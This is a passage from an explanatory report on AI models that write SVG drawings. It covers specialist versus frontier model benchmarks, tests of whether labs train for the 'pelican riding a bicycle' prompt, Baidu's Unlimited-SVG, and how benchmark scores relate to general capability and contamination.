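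Three graphic designers also tried to edit some of the copies in Adobe Illustrator. SuperSVG's pictures were more accurate than LayerPeeler's, but the designers completed only 13% of the tasks on SuperSVG's files, compared with 71% on files from LayerPeeler, which separates a picture into layers before tracing it. Pass@1 is a strict measure, however. The designers completed 24 of 45 attempts at edits that had failed Pass@1 in a second round, because they could use more clicks and other tools.

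The two small language models failed simply because their copies were poor. StarVector produced a usable file for only 16 of 173 pictures in the main set. OmniSVG produced one for 166, but its PSNR was 11.1, compared with 26.1 for VTracer. Zhu and colleagues did not test InternSVG or any general frontier model, so their results don't show whether the best specialist models write more editable files than large models do.

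SArena's illustration scores may not be a reliable guide to usefulness. InternSVG learned illustrations partly from VTracer's output, and VTracer's files passed only 4% of the one-click edits. A model that imitates tracings well could score highly on SArena and still produce files that are hard to edit.

### Ageing opponents

The large models in these comparisons are old by the standards of late 2026. *UniSVG*, from August 2025, used GPT-4V from 2023, Gemini 1.5 Pro from 2024 and Claude 3.7 from February 2025. The newest Claude model in SArena's published results is from May 2025. When VectorGym's small model matched GPT-4o in March 2026, GPT-4o was almost two years old.

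General models have since improved a great deal at drawing with code. *The Pelican comparison grid for Astra is pretty interesting* (Willison, September 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the earlier GPT-5.6 models on one drawing request. Willison judged Astra's drawing at its lowest reasoning setting, which cost 9.55 cents, better than anything GPT-5.6 Sol drew at any setting. This is one person's opinion of one subject, but the difference was large, and Willison described even Sol's best attempt as a bunch of abstract shapes.

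By November, Willison saw this as a trend among frontier models released in the second half of the year (*Code-driven AI illustrations are more useful than images from dedicated image models*, 2026). Google's Gemini 4 Neon made a detailed conservation poster as an SVG file, so a designer can edit its lettering and statistics directly. The poster needed several rounds of correction, partly because the software Willison used could not render SVG, which kept the model from seeing that some text didn't fit its box.

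Of the comparisons described earlier, those against the newest models gave mixed results. VFIG, the diagram model, beat one large model from early 2026 but lost to two from 2025. PlayGround's small layout models were only slightly ahead of GPT-5.6 Luna. Astra clearly surpassed Luna's generation at drawing, so PlayGround's lead may not hold against newer models.

Rerunning the old benchmarks with new models would help, but FID might not reflect their progress, because a general model can get better at drawing without getting closer to the style of one icon collection. On SArena's icons, Claude Sonnet 4 matched the requests slightly better than its predecessor, Claude 3.7, but had a slightly worse FID (15.8 versus 14.4).

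### When the matched test is the right one

A test that resembles the training data is the most relevant one for someone who needs exactly the kind of drawings a specialist was trained to make. A publisher of chemistry textbooks needs correct molecules in a consistent style. A company with its own icon set may want every new icon to have the same margins and line widths, so a low FID against that set would be an advantage. In a blind comparison by 30 designers and engineers, SVGen scored 9.64 out of 10 for the practical usability of its icons, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 6.58. The scores come from rankings, so they show a consistent preference but not how large the difference was.

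Small models can also be faster, although writing longer files reduces their advantage. SVGen's 3-billion-parameter StarCoder2 version took 8.2 seconds to write an average of 1,900 tokens, while Qwen2.5-72B took 11.9 seconds to write 267. The small model was about ten times as fast per token but took only about 30% less time per drawing.

If a graphics processor costs $3 an hour, those 8.2 seconds cost about 0.7 cents on one processor, or 5.5 cents if the team used all eight in its machine. Astra's cheapest pelican cost 9.55 cents, though a pelican on a bicycle is harder to draw than most icons. The specialist also has training costs. VectorGym's reinforcement learning took 384 processor-hours, or $1,152 at the same price, enough for about 12,000 such drawings by Astra. A specialist can therefore save money at high volume if its drawings are good enough for the job. A buyer can check that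 by testing it on a sample of their own past requests, including a few edits to the finished files.

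## Can an outsider tell targeted training from general ability in a released model?

An outsider can sometimes tell whether a developer trained a model on one famous drawing request by checking whether it does equally well on similar requests. It is much harder to tell whether the developer trained it on drawing in general, because such training and greater general ability both improve every drawing.

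### A pelican, a flamingo and a sloth

Since October 2024, Willison has tested new models by asking for an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle. On 16 April 2026, he compared two models released that day, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. A compressed copy of Qwen running on a laptop drew a correctly shaped bicycle frame, but Opus did not. Opus got the frame wrong in a different way on a second attempt at its highest thinking setting.

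The pelican test is famous enough that a developer might train for it, so Willison also tried a request he had kept in reserve, a flamingo riding a unicycle. Qwen won again, with a flamingo that wore sunglasses and a bow tie. Willison found Opus's flamingo competent but dull.

Until then, Willison had seen a loose link between how well a model drew pelicans and how useful it was in general. Willison thought this result broke the link, because a 21-gigabyte copy of Qwen was very unlikely to be more useful than Anthropic's latest model. One exception doesn't disprove a trend across many models, but it does show that a model can draw a good pelican without being strong overall.

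The evidence that Qwen draws better is weak. Willison compared only two drawings by Qwen with three by Opus, and he was the only judge and knew which model had made each one. If the two models were equally good, Qwen would still win both requests a quarter of the time. Alibaba has not disclosed what it trained the model on. The flamingo is also a weak check for targeted training. It is another large water bird on a pedal-powered machine, so training on pelicans riding bicycles would probably improve that drawing too.

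Topfi, a commenter on the technology forum Hacker News, tried a less similar prompt in July 2026, asking Qwen and Opus for a sloth riding a skateboard. Topfi found Qwen's drawing barely recognisable and Opus's far better. The prompt came from a comment Topfi was answering, so Topfi did not choose it to trip up Qwen. Topfi also reports that another model, Grok 4 Fast, drew a fairly good pelican but a barely recognisable mushroom in a rowboat. Topfi suspects that examples of popular tests got into the training data, but can't say whether this was by accident or on purpose.

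With only one sloth from each model, this could be chance too. Topfi also used a hosted copy of Qwen, while Willison used a compressed one. Compression usually makes a model worse, so this difference is unlikely to explain why the hosted copy failed.

In *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?*, Willison (2025) argued that a company that trained a model specifically to draw a pelican on a bicycle would get caught, because anyone impressed by the drawing would try other animals and vehicles. Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI employee, has denied that OpenAI optimises for SVG art, but his denial covers only that company. Detecting such training takes more than a few drawings, because one bad drawing of a sloth could result from a hard subject or an unlucky attempt.

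### Forty-eight requests instead of one

Castillo (2026), in *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?*, ran this check on a larger scale in July. The experiment combined eight animals (pelican, flamingo, heron, otter, raccoon, antelope, whale and cat) with six vehicles (bicycle, unicycle, skateboard, scooter, plane and boat) to make 48 requests. Seven models drew each one three times, producing 1,008 drawings. Four of the models were American (Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash) and three were Chinese (DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max).

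For each picture, GPT-5.6 Luna rated the animal, the vehicle and the coherence of the action from 1 to 5. Castillo averaged the three ratings to get the picture's score.

Pelicans came sixth among the eight animals and bicycles fifth among the six vehicles. The pelican on a bicycle came 42nd out of 48. These low ranks alone don't rule out targeted training, because bicycles are hard to draw, and a model trained to draw them could still draw them worse than skateboards. In two thirds of the bicycle pictures, the judge noted a missing or disconnected part, such as a wheel, the handlebars or the pedals.

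A grid makes it possible to allow for difficulty. Here is a made-up example with two animals and two vehicles:

| Drawing | Average model | Model trained on the famous request | Model trained on all kinds of drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pelican on a bicycle | 3.0 | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| Pelican on a boat | 3.6 | 3.6 | 4.4 |
| Cat on a bicycle | 3.4 | 3.4 | 4.2 |
| Cat on a boat | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| Boost for the exact combination | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |

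The last row is the score for the pelican on a bicycle, minus the scores for the pelican on a boat and the cat on a bicycle, plus the score for the cat on a boat. For the average model, a drawing with a bicycle scores 0.6 points lower than one with a boat, whichever animal is riding, so the result is zero. Training on the famous request raises only that request's score, which gives a boost of 1.0. Training on all kinds of drawing raises all four scores by 0.8, and the increases cancel out.

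Castillo applied the same idea to the whole grid with a regression, a formula fitted to all 1,008 scores:

score = lab + pair + p × pelican + b × bicycle + c × pelican × bicycle + error

The lab term is a company's overall level, and the pair term is the difficulty of each of the 48 combinations. The variables "pelican" and "bicycle" are each 1 if the request includes that item and 0 if it doesn't. For each company, p and b measure its advantage on pelicans and on bicycles relative to the average company, and c measures any further advantage on the exact combination.

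The pelican effects ranged from −0.11 to +0.14 points, and none was close to statistically significant. The bicycle effects ranged from −0.18 for Grok 4.5 to +0.27 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Gemini's effect had a p-value of 0.022, so an estimate at least this far from zero would turn up about 2% of the time if there were no real effect. But with 21 effects tested, about one should fall below the usual threshold of 0.05 by chance. A standard correction for the number of tests lowers the threshold to about 0.002, which Gemini's result doesn't meet. The largest boost for the exact combination was +0.35, for GLM-5.2, with a p-value of 0.12.

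### What the grid could have missed

These results are evidence against a large boost but can't exclude a modest one. Castillo puts the 95% confidence intervals at about ±0.6 points on average, on a scale that spans four points. The p-values imply narrower intervals for the bicycle effects, around ±0.23, so the widest are probably for the exact combination, which each model drew only three times. Halving the intervals would take about four times as many drawings, which might raise the cost from roughly $80 to $320.

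The regression would also fail to detect a boost shared by every company, because p, b and c compare each company with the average. If all seven had trained on the famous request to the same extent, the pair term would absorb the improvement and the request would look easier. Its rank of 42nd makes this less likely, but it might have ranked lower without such training. Adding models from before the test became famous could help, if their drawings are good enough to compare.

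Castillo also looked for signs of a memorised picture, using Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to record which way each subject faced and what else was in the scene. All 21 pelicans on bicycles faced right, and no other combination always faced the same way. But 78% of all pelicans and 81% of all animals on bicycles also faced right, as did antelopes and pelicans on scooters in 20 of 21 cases. The extra details weren't unusual either, and some other combinations were more predictable, such as the flamingo on a boat, which had a sun in every picture.

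Every score came from one AI judge, and Castillo didn't measure how consistently it rates the same picture. A general bias toward one company's style would matter little, because it would raise that company's scores across the whole grid and cancel out. Random errors are a bigger problem because they widen the intervals and can hide a real boost.

All seven models are large, so the experiment can't settle whether Alibaba trained the much smaller Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on pelicans. The most closely related model tested, Qwen3.7-Max, showed no significant boost. Anyone with a suitable laptop could run the same grid on the small model, with a sloth added to the animals, and pay only for the judge. If Topfi is right, the pelican on a bicycle should score well above what the rest of the grid predicts.

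A clean result would not rule out domain-wide optimisation, which is training that improves a whole domain, such as all SVG drawing, and not only a known test item. Castillo thinks this is the more plausible explanation and reports that Google openly does it. Such training would raise the lab term in the regression, as in the last column of the made-up grid. So would training on a narrower subject that covers the whole grid, such as animals on vehicles. But the lab term also rises when a company's model is better at everything, and the regression can't separate these causes.

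More varied requests can expose that narrower kind of training. Tom Gally's website *Pelican-bicycle alternatives* (2026) lists 30 of them, including an octopus operating a pipe organ and a lobster polishing a harp, with drawings by models from 2025 and 2026. Practice at drawing animals on vehicles should help less with these. The site's code also includes a notice asking AI companies not to train on its pages, which may keep the requests useful for longer. But all 30 are requests for SVG, so a model trained on every kind of drawing would do well on them too.

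### Unlimited-SVG

The Chinese company Baidu released Unlimited-SVG, a model that turns images into SVG code, on 1 December 2026. Its architecture is better known than its training. TechNode's *Baidu opens image-to-vector model built on DeepSeek-OCR* (2026) reports that it has about 3 billion parameters, with around 500 million active per token. It is built on DeepSeek-OCR, a model for reading text in images. Baidu intends Unlimited-SVG for photographs, screenshots, floor plans, mechanical drawings and diagrams from research papers.

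Zhao Guangli (赵广立, 2026), in *像人一样“画”出原始图像，百度新模型开源*, a Chinese news report on the release, presents Unlimited-SVG as a breakthrough. Zhao writes that the visual perception needed to turn complex images into structured SVG had mainly belonged to frontier models such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, and that Unlimited-SVG is the first to bring it to a model with about half a billion active parameters. Neither this report nor TechNode's includes a benchmark score or describes the training data, so readers can't judge from them how close the small model comes to the frontier models.

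The comparison also measures copying rather than drawing from a description, so Unlimited-SVG's release is little evidence of which model draws the best pelican. Small specialist models, including InternSVG, were already the strongest at copying.

Some of Unlimited-SVG's strength probably comes from its image encoder, the part that turns a picture into tokens. The encoder is called DeepEncoder, and *Unlimited OCR Works* (2026) explains how it works:

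1. A first network, SAM-ViT, processes the image in detail, but compares each small patch only with others in the same window.
2. A compression step reduces the number of tokens by a factor of 16.
3. A second network, CLIP-ViT, relates all the remaining tokens to one another.

This order saves memory because the memory-heavy comparison across the whole image happens only after compression. It may also suit vector drawing, because SAM-ViT comes from a model made to outline objects, and finding outlines is a large part of turning a picture into shapes.

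Baidu's headline efficiency figure is that the encoder compresses a 2,048 × 2,048-pixel image into 1,024 tokens, or one token per 64 × 64-pixel block. In *Unlimited OCR Works*, the same encoder compresses 1,024 × 1,024 pixels into 256 tokens, which is the same ratio. The compression therefore comes from DeepSeek-OCR and can't be credited to Baidu's SVG training.

The rest of the architecture looks inherited as well. *Unlimited OCR Works 2* (2026) describes an earlier model in Baidu's text-reading series that pairs DeepEncoder with a mixture-of-experts decoder, the part that writes the output. The decoder has 3 billion parameters, 500 million of them active, the same as Unlimited-SVG. The text-reading model also has an attention mechanism that keeps memory use constant as the output grows. A similar mechanism would help Unlimited-SVG with long drawings. Baidu says the model can write drawings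 of more than 10,000 tokens in real time, but the launch reports attribute this only to the sparse decoder and the compressed input.

A model that reads documents already has to find small print, keep track of where things are and write long outputs without errors, all of which help in copying a floor plan. Reading documents depends much less on working out which shapes lie behind others or how to group them into layers. Zhao Guangli reports that Unlimited-SVG does both, so those skills are the most likely to come from Baidu's own training.

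Outsiders could test this, because Baidu has released Unlimited-SVG under a licence that allows free use. They could fine-tune DeepSeek-OCR on a public dataset such as SAgoge and compare the result with Unlimited-SVG on new images. If the two did about equally well, the base model and ordinary SVG data would be enough to explain Baidu's result. A large gap would point to Baidu's data or training methods. To measure how much the encoder contributes, they could train a second version with a different encoder but the same decoder and data.

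An outsider would need to choose the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its tokens, carefully for each task. According to Yang Liang (杨亮, 2026) in *百度开源文心 Unlimited SVG*, Baidu recommends a low temperature for technical drawings and charts, where geometry and text must be exact, and a higher one for photographs, where the model might otherwise repeat the same strokes. A comparison that used one temperature for everything could make the model look worse than it is.

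### Ruling out the other explanations

Targeted data is only one possible reason for a small model's win. Chance is another, and it is the easiest to rule out, since that only requires comparing more drawings. *RULER* (2026) made a large enough comparison. It trained Qwen3-8B with a reward based on a list of criteria for each drawing. People then compared the trained model's drawings with those of other models on 150 requests, without knowing which model had made them. They preferred the trained model on 122 requests and the original Qwen3-8B on 14, with 14 ties. Against Qwen3-32B, which is four times the size, the trained model won 84 to 43, with 23 ties.

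Luck can't plausibly explain either result. But even a 66% win rate, as in the second result, would take about 75 comparisons without ties to detect reliably, far more than the handful of drawings by Qwen and Opus provide.

A tester needs to try many different requests, as well as repeat each one, because a model may misread the wording of any single request. When Castillo asked for an animal riding a plane, models often drew the animal standing on a flat surface, apparently taking "plane" in the geometric sense. The program that listed each picture's contents found no vehicle in 25 of the 168 plane pictures.

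A larger sample wouldn't correct for the judge's taste. Willison chose Qwen's flamingo partly because of a funny comment in the code, which doesn't appear in the picture, and noted that the unicycle's spokes were too long. A fairer test would hide the code and the models' names and ask several people to rate accuracy and charm separately. If Qwen led only on charm, Willison's verdict would show little about its ability to place shapes. *RULER* needed human judges for a similar reason. Its model's score for illustrations rose from 0.432 to 0.693, but the scoring criteria were much like those in the model's reward, so the gain could have reflected only the scorer's preferences.

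Longer reasoning could also help a small model by giving it more chances to plan a drawing and check the coordinates. To test this, someone could compare the two models with reasoning switched off, then with the same number of reasoning tokens, and see whether the lead changes. Opus's second attempt shows that more thinking doesn't always fix a bicycle frame, but it doesn't show how much reasoning helped Qwen's drawing. Asking every model for the same level of effort, as Castillo did, only partly solves the problem because companies define the levels differently. On Gally's site, DeepSeek V4 Pro took 1 minute 36 seconds to draw the octopus at the organ, while Qwen3.8 Max took 12 minutes 37 seconds. Server speed and the length of the drawing also affect these times, so token counts would be a better measure of reasoning.

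### Architecture, data and distillation

Separating architecture from training requires models of the same design with different training. *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* (2026), a November paper on Nvidia's models for visual code, comes close. It compares specialists with general models of the same total and active size, and also includes two models from the generation before Qwen3.6:

| Model | Total / active parameters | SVG from text, CLIP | SVG from text, aesthetic score | Web page from a screenshot | Code from an image, share that compiles |
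|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, general | 30B / 3B | 0.218 | 4.31 | 0.753 | 20.3% |
| Nvidia, visual code | 30B / 3B | 0.248 | 4.63 | 0.931 | 94.3% |
| Nvidia, general | 120B / 12B | 0.259 | 4.80 | 0.903 | 83.8% |
| Nvidia, visual code | 120B / 12B | 0.286 | 4.77 | 0.948 | 97.1% |
| Qwen3.5 | 35B / 3B | – | – | 0.915 | 70.4% |
| Qwen3.5 | 122B / 10B | – | – | 0.915 | 65.3% |

The 30-billion-parameter specialist closes about three quarters of the CLIP gap between the general model of the same size and the one four times as large. It scores higher than the larger general model on web pages and on writing code from images. Size can't explain these results, and architecture probably can't either, assuming each specialist has the same design as its general counterpart. Training matters at the larger size too, where the specialist has a higher CLIP score than the general model but a slightly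 lower aesthetic score.

In the Qwen rows, the smaller Qwen3.5 model matches the larger one on web pages, does slightly better at writing code that compiles, and scores far higher than Nvidia's general model of similar size. Alibaba's training therefore seems to have made even its small models good at visual code, months before Qwen3.6 drew its pelican. This fits domain-wide optimisation better than training on a single request, but it isn't proof, because building web pages differs from drawing animals and the paper has no scores for Qwen at drawing SVG from text. Alibaba also doesn't appear to have made a pure drawing specialist. *Compositional SVG Generation via VLM-Driven Hierarchical Semantic Parsing* (2026) classes Qwen3.6-35B-A3B as a general-purpose model alongside Gemini-3-flash, separately from specialists such as InternSVG.

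An outsider can test for SVG-specific training by asking Qwen and a comparable model for the same pictures in another drawing language, such as TikZ, which scientists use for diagrams. If Qwen's lead over the other model disappeared, its strength would probably come from practice with SVG. If the lead held, Qwen would have either a broader skill at placing shapes or training in several drawing languages.

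Since anyone can download Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an outsider can also measure how much probability it gives to the tokens of existing SVG files. If it predicts an artist's older icons much better than icons the same artist published after the model's release, it probably trained on the older ones. This test can show that a collection was in the training data, but not whether Alibaba added it deliberately or picked it up with the rest of the web.

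Distillation is the hardest explanation to test from outside, because a model that learned from a larger model's drawings has also trained on drawing data. Shared habits, such as the captions Qwen wrote in both of Willison's pictures, might reveal distillation. A tester could collect a few hundred drawings from Qwen and from several possible teachers and count how often each model adds captions, comments or sunglasses. A close match with one teacher would suggest distillation, but two models can also learn the same habits from the same public files. Alibaba could get a firmer answer by training two copies of the model on the same requests, one with drawings by a larger model and the other with drawings by people.

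## What does a high score in one domain say about general capability?

A high score in one domain is good evidence of general capability if the model was trained in much the same way as the models it is compared with. Among models trained in similar ways, those that do better in one domain tend to do better in others. Targeted training makes the score unreliable evidence, because it can raise a model's scores in one domain without changing its other abilities.

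### How closely scores move together

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared how 17 benchmarks rank the same models. The median rank correlation between two benchmarks was 0.73, where 1 means the same order and 0 means unrelated orders. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. A model's rank on a mathematics test therefore predicts its rank in coding almost as well as it predicts its rank on another mathematics test.

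In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed a similar pattern in people, with those who do well on one mental test tending to do well on others. He proposed a general factor, a component shared by all the scores. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, looked for such a factor in the scores of 591 language models on 12 tests. Every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 66% of the variation in scores. In people, the average correlation is usually 0.45 to 0.50, and the general factor usually accounts for 40 to 50% of the variation.

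The choice of tests probably makes the factor look stronger than it is. Nine of the 12 tests use questions from a single collection, MMLU, and none measures spatial ability, which drawing depends on. Ilić and Gignac acknowledge that this narrow range may have inflated their figure, and they leave open whether the factor reflects intelligence or only achievement. Models' scores on the factor rose steeply with size up to about 10 billion parameters and more slowly after that, so size differences matter a good deal among small models.

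Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, analysed 77 models from 21 families on eight benchmarks. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of scores that capture most of the variation between models. The first component, roughly an average of all the benchmarks, captured nearly 80% of that variation, and the first three together captured about 97%. Within each family, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute. The team also used similar components to predict GPT-4's performance on multi-step agent tasks from the results of much weaker models.

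Models with unusual training data did not fit as well. The Phi models, which are small and trained on synthetic text, scored far higher on the first component than their training compute would suggest. Ruan and colleagues think this is partly because the compute estimates exclude the compute used to generate that text. Phi also benefited from step-by-step reasoning at a smaller scale than other families, but its scores then improved more slowly as scale increased. Models trained mainly on code followed the same pattern.

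Later studies agree that there is a large shared component but not on its size, and the results depend heavily on which tests are included. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor explains 75% of the variation among 156 models on 10 benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) used a larger and more varied set of benchmarks and found that the first component explains only about half. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier analysis of 29 models that found three correlated factors.

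The shared component may also be shrinking. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) estimates its share of the variance in scores at 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and at 64% for models released from September 2024 on, when developers began training models specifically to reason. But the second estimate is based on only four models and four benchmarks, and in a sample that small, even unrelated scores could produce a first component that large.

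### From a drawing score to the wrong conclusion

A simple formula shows how a reader gets from a score to a conclusion about general capability:

z = λg + s

Here z is a model's score on a benchmark, g is the model's general factor, and s is the part specific to the domain. All three are measured in standard deviations from the average model. The loading λ is the weight of the general factor in that benchmark.

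Suppose z and g each have a variance of 1 and λ is 0.8, close to the average of 0.81 that Ilić and Gignac found. If s is unrelated to g, its variance is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36 and its standard deviation is 0.6. Two benchmarks from different domains would then correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, close to Epoch AI's 0.68. For a typical model, the best estimate of g from a single score is λz.

Now take an invented drawing specialist with g = −0.5 and s = 2. Its drawing score is

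z = 0.8 × (−0.5) + 2 = 1.6

A reader who knows only this score and the usual correlation would infer

g = 0.8 × 1.6 = 1.28

If general capability follows a bell curve, the reader would place the specialist above 90% of models, but it is above only 31%. The usual 95% range around the estimate doesn't correct the error, because it runs from about 0.1 to 2.5 and the true value is −0.5.

The arithmetic is correct, but the assumption about s is wrong. Among ordinary models, s has a standard deviation of 0.6, so only about one in 2,300 would have a value of 2 or more. A developer can produce such a value on purpose by training a model on millions of SVG files. The correlation describes models that had broadly similar training, which the specialist did not. Readers can't detect this problem from the score alone, because a strong generalist with g = 1.6 and s = 0.32 would also score 1.6.

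Even when no specialist models are included, the usual correlations between benchmarks are a poor guide to choosing between models of similar ability. Epoch AI notes that models released years apart will rank in the same order on almost any benchmark, which raises the correlations. Suppose the comparison covers only recent models, and the standard deviation of their general factor is half that of all models. The shared variance falls from 0.64 to 0.16, while the domain-specific variance stays at 0.36. The correlation between two benchmarks then falls from 0.64 to 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.36) = 0.31.

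### One ability or many?

The general factor is a statistical summary that doesn't show why scores rise together. Epoch AI's 2025 analysis describes two possible worlds that would produce much the same benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each needs its own work, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all.

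The second component in Epoch AI's data is weak evidence for the contingent world, because it was only borderline significant. It gave high weights to tests of computer use and other agent tasks, and negative weights to tests of vision and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all Claude models, hence the name "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and this did not also make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

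Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (May 2026) found a similar profile with a different method. Most generations of Claude did better at software engineering, and worse at mathematics, than their overall level would predict. But for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, the shortfall in mathematics was about one point or less on a scale where 20 points separate Claude 3.5 Sonnet from GPT-5.

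These differences are small compared with the shared component, and no component after the first was clearly larger than chance would produce. Frontier developers train their models on nearly everything, and a reader comparing two such models can still learn a lot from one good benchmark. Scores on drawing-like tasks also seem to follow the shared component, at least among general models. CadEval, a test of computer-aided design, has a weight of 0.24 in Epoch AI's first component. A leading software engineering test has a weight of 0.23, and the highest-weighted benchmark, a set of difficult science questions, has a weight of 0.30.

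Developers train a small drawing specialist for only one ability. In the deep world, that training would also make the model better at law or chemistry. The evidence on transfer described earlier is patchy, and the clearest gains are in tasks close to drawing, so the contingent world seems the safer assumption for narrow training. The score is still a valid measure of how well the specialist draws, whatever its general factor.

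### Training on the test task

Narrow preparation can also distort comparisons between general models. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, tested this on 56 models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They define "training on the test task" as any practice that uses knowledge of the evaluation during training, such as adding question-and-answer data to pretraining, or choosing a data mixture by its benchmark results, as the developers of Gemma and Llama 3 did. The researchers do not consider this cheating.

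They split the models at November 2023, about when developers began to report such practices, and fitted this formula to the scores:

accuracy = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

C is the pretraining compute, c is the point at which a model starts to do better than guessing, and r is the accuracy of random guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the advantage of newer models at equal compute. This advantage was 7 percentage points on MMLU, a general knowledge test, and 19 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

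The team then gave every model the same preparation for each test, with three passes over about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models improved greatly and the newer ones only a little, which brought θ close to zero on both tests. The newer models' advantage at equal compute therefore seems to have come mainly from better preparation. Many newer models also had more compute, and that advantage remained.

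As a check, the researchers created a similar gap by fine-tuning copies of the older models on the task data. These copies outperformed the originals by slightly more than the newer models had. When they then fine-tuned both the copies and the originals, the difference disappeared.

Another experiment helps to rule out memorised questions as the reason for newer models' lead on MMLU. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, the standard method compares the probabilities a model assigns to each possible answer, without listing the options. Scored this way, newer models had no advantage. When the team rewrote the same questions in the style of MMLU, with all four options listed, newer models were well ahead. If they had memorised the questions, they should have had an advantage in the original format too. The newer models were better at multiple choice, and they lost their lead on MMLU when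 the team removed the listed options.

Preparation has an especially large effect on what small models appear able to do. Before it, older models needed about 10²² operations of pretraining to do better than guessing on MMLU, roughly what Pythia 6.9B used. After training on 64,000 practice examples, they needed only about 6 × 10²⁰, roughly what Pythia 410M used.

### Equal preparation as a correction

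In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) extended the method to 24 benchmarks and 61 models of up to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model separately for each benchmark, producing 1,464 fine-tuned models, and compared the rankings before and after. They measured agreement between benchmarks with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

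| Measure | Models as released | After equal fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Newer models' lead on MMLU, at equal compute | 7 points | Not significant |
| Newer models' lead on GSM8K, at equal compute | 19 points | Not significant |
| Average agreement between benchmarks (τ) | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Share of the first component, all models | 70% | 86% |
| Share of the first component, Qwen models only | 74% | 93% |

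The first two rows are from Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues and the rest from Zhang and colleagues. Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.52 means two benchmarks rank about 76% of model pairs in the same order, and a τ of 0.76 means they rank 88% in the same order. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

In the earlier formula, equal preparation gives every model about the same s, so the remaining differences come mostly from g. If every model in the invented example trained on drawings until its s reached 2, the average model would score 2.0 and the specialist would still score 1.6, so the specialist would go from 1.6 above the average to 0.4 below it. This assumes that further training would not improve the specialist and that the other models can gain as much as it did.

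Zhang and colleagues have some evidence that fine-tuning does not create the agreement by making all the models alike. They measured how well the original models predicted text from Wikipedia, a question-and-answer site and scientific papers, all published in 2025, after the models' release. For models without instruction training, the ranking on this new text agreed well with the rankings after fine-tuning (τ = 0.78), so the differences existed before fine-tuning. For instruction-tuned models, τ was only 0.51, so using this test without fine-tuning first would probably work poorly for a finished drawing specialist.

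Neither team tested drawing, and most of the 24 benchmarks are multiple-choice. The closest equivalent for SVG is the *UniSVG* result described earlier, in which training two small models on the same drawings cut the gap between them by more than half. Nobody has done this with a small specialist and a frontier model, and many companies don't let outsiders fine-tune their best models. Any model can be given a few worked examples in its prompt, but Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues consider this much weaker preparation than training on hundreds of thousands.

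Many benchmarks also lack training data. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) avoids the need for it by training each model on a single example from the benchmark and then using reinforcement learning on the remaining questions. Model rankings on two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, agreed much better afterwards. The method still requires access to a model's parameters.

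### Contamination, test practice and domain training

Contamination means that test items, or close copies of them, were in the training data. Practising for a test teaches a model the form of the questions and what counts as a correct answer, without using the actual items. Domain training teaches the skill that the test is meant to sample. All three raise the score, but the gains should carry over to different things:

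| Training data | New items in the same format | Same domain, different format | Other domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test items or close copies | Little gain | Little gain | No gain |
| Practice in the test's format | Gain | Little gain | Gain only where the format is the same |
| The whole domain | Gain | Gain | Uncertain |

The ARC and HellaSwag experiment fits the middle row, because practice at multiple choice helped on other tests with listed options but not on the same questions when the options were removed. In drawing, InternSVG's perfect score on cropping probably reflects a learned convention, whereas its better reading of shapes on an outside test seems to come from domain training.

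A training set can contain all three at once, and the boundary between the last two depends on the test. If a benchmark tests drawing SVG icons, training on icons is both practice for the benchmark and domain training. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare such practice to runners training at altitude for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, a high-altitude city. Those runners had an advantage, but the organisers did not ban altitude training, and athletes came to regard it as a good way to train. The benchmark score is misleading only when someone treats it as evidence of a broader skill.

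Contamination cannot be defended in the same way, and it can be hard to find. *BAITBENCH* (2026) reviews several ways it happens. Developers often search their data for exact matches with test items, but this misses paraphrases and datasets derived from the benchmark. Related samples, such as two recoloured copies of one icon, can also end up split between the training and test data. Even with clean data, a developer who repeatedly checks versions of a model on the same test set and keeps the best one is fitting the model to that test.

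Searching for exact matches between training and test files works especially poorly for SVG, because many different files can draw the same picture. A better search would render the files at the same size and compare the images, then look for near-duplicates in the requests.

### What a reader can check

**Scores in unrelated domains.** Suppose the invented specialist also takes three tests far from drawing, such as law, chemistry and translation, and has no special training in any of them. With g = −0.5 it scores −0.4 on each. For k tests with the same loading, the best estimate of g is

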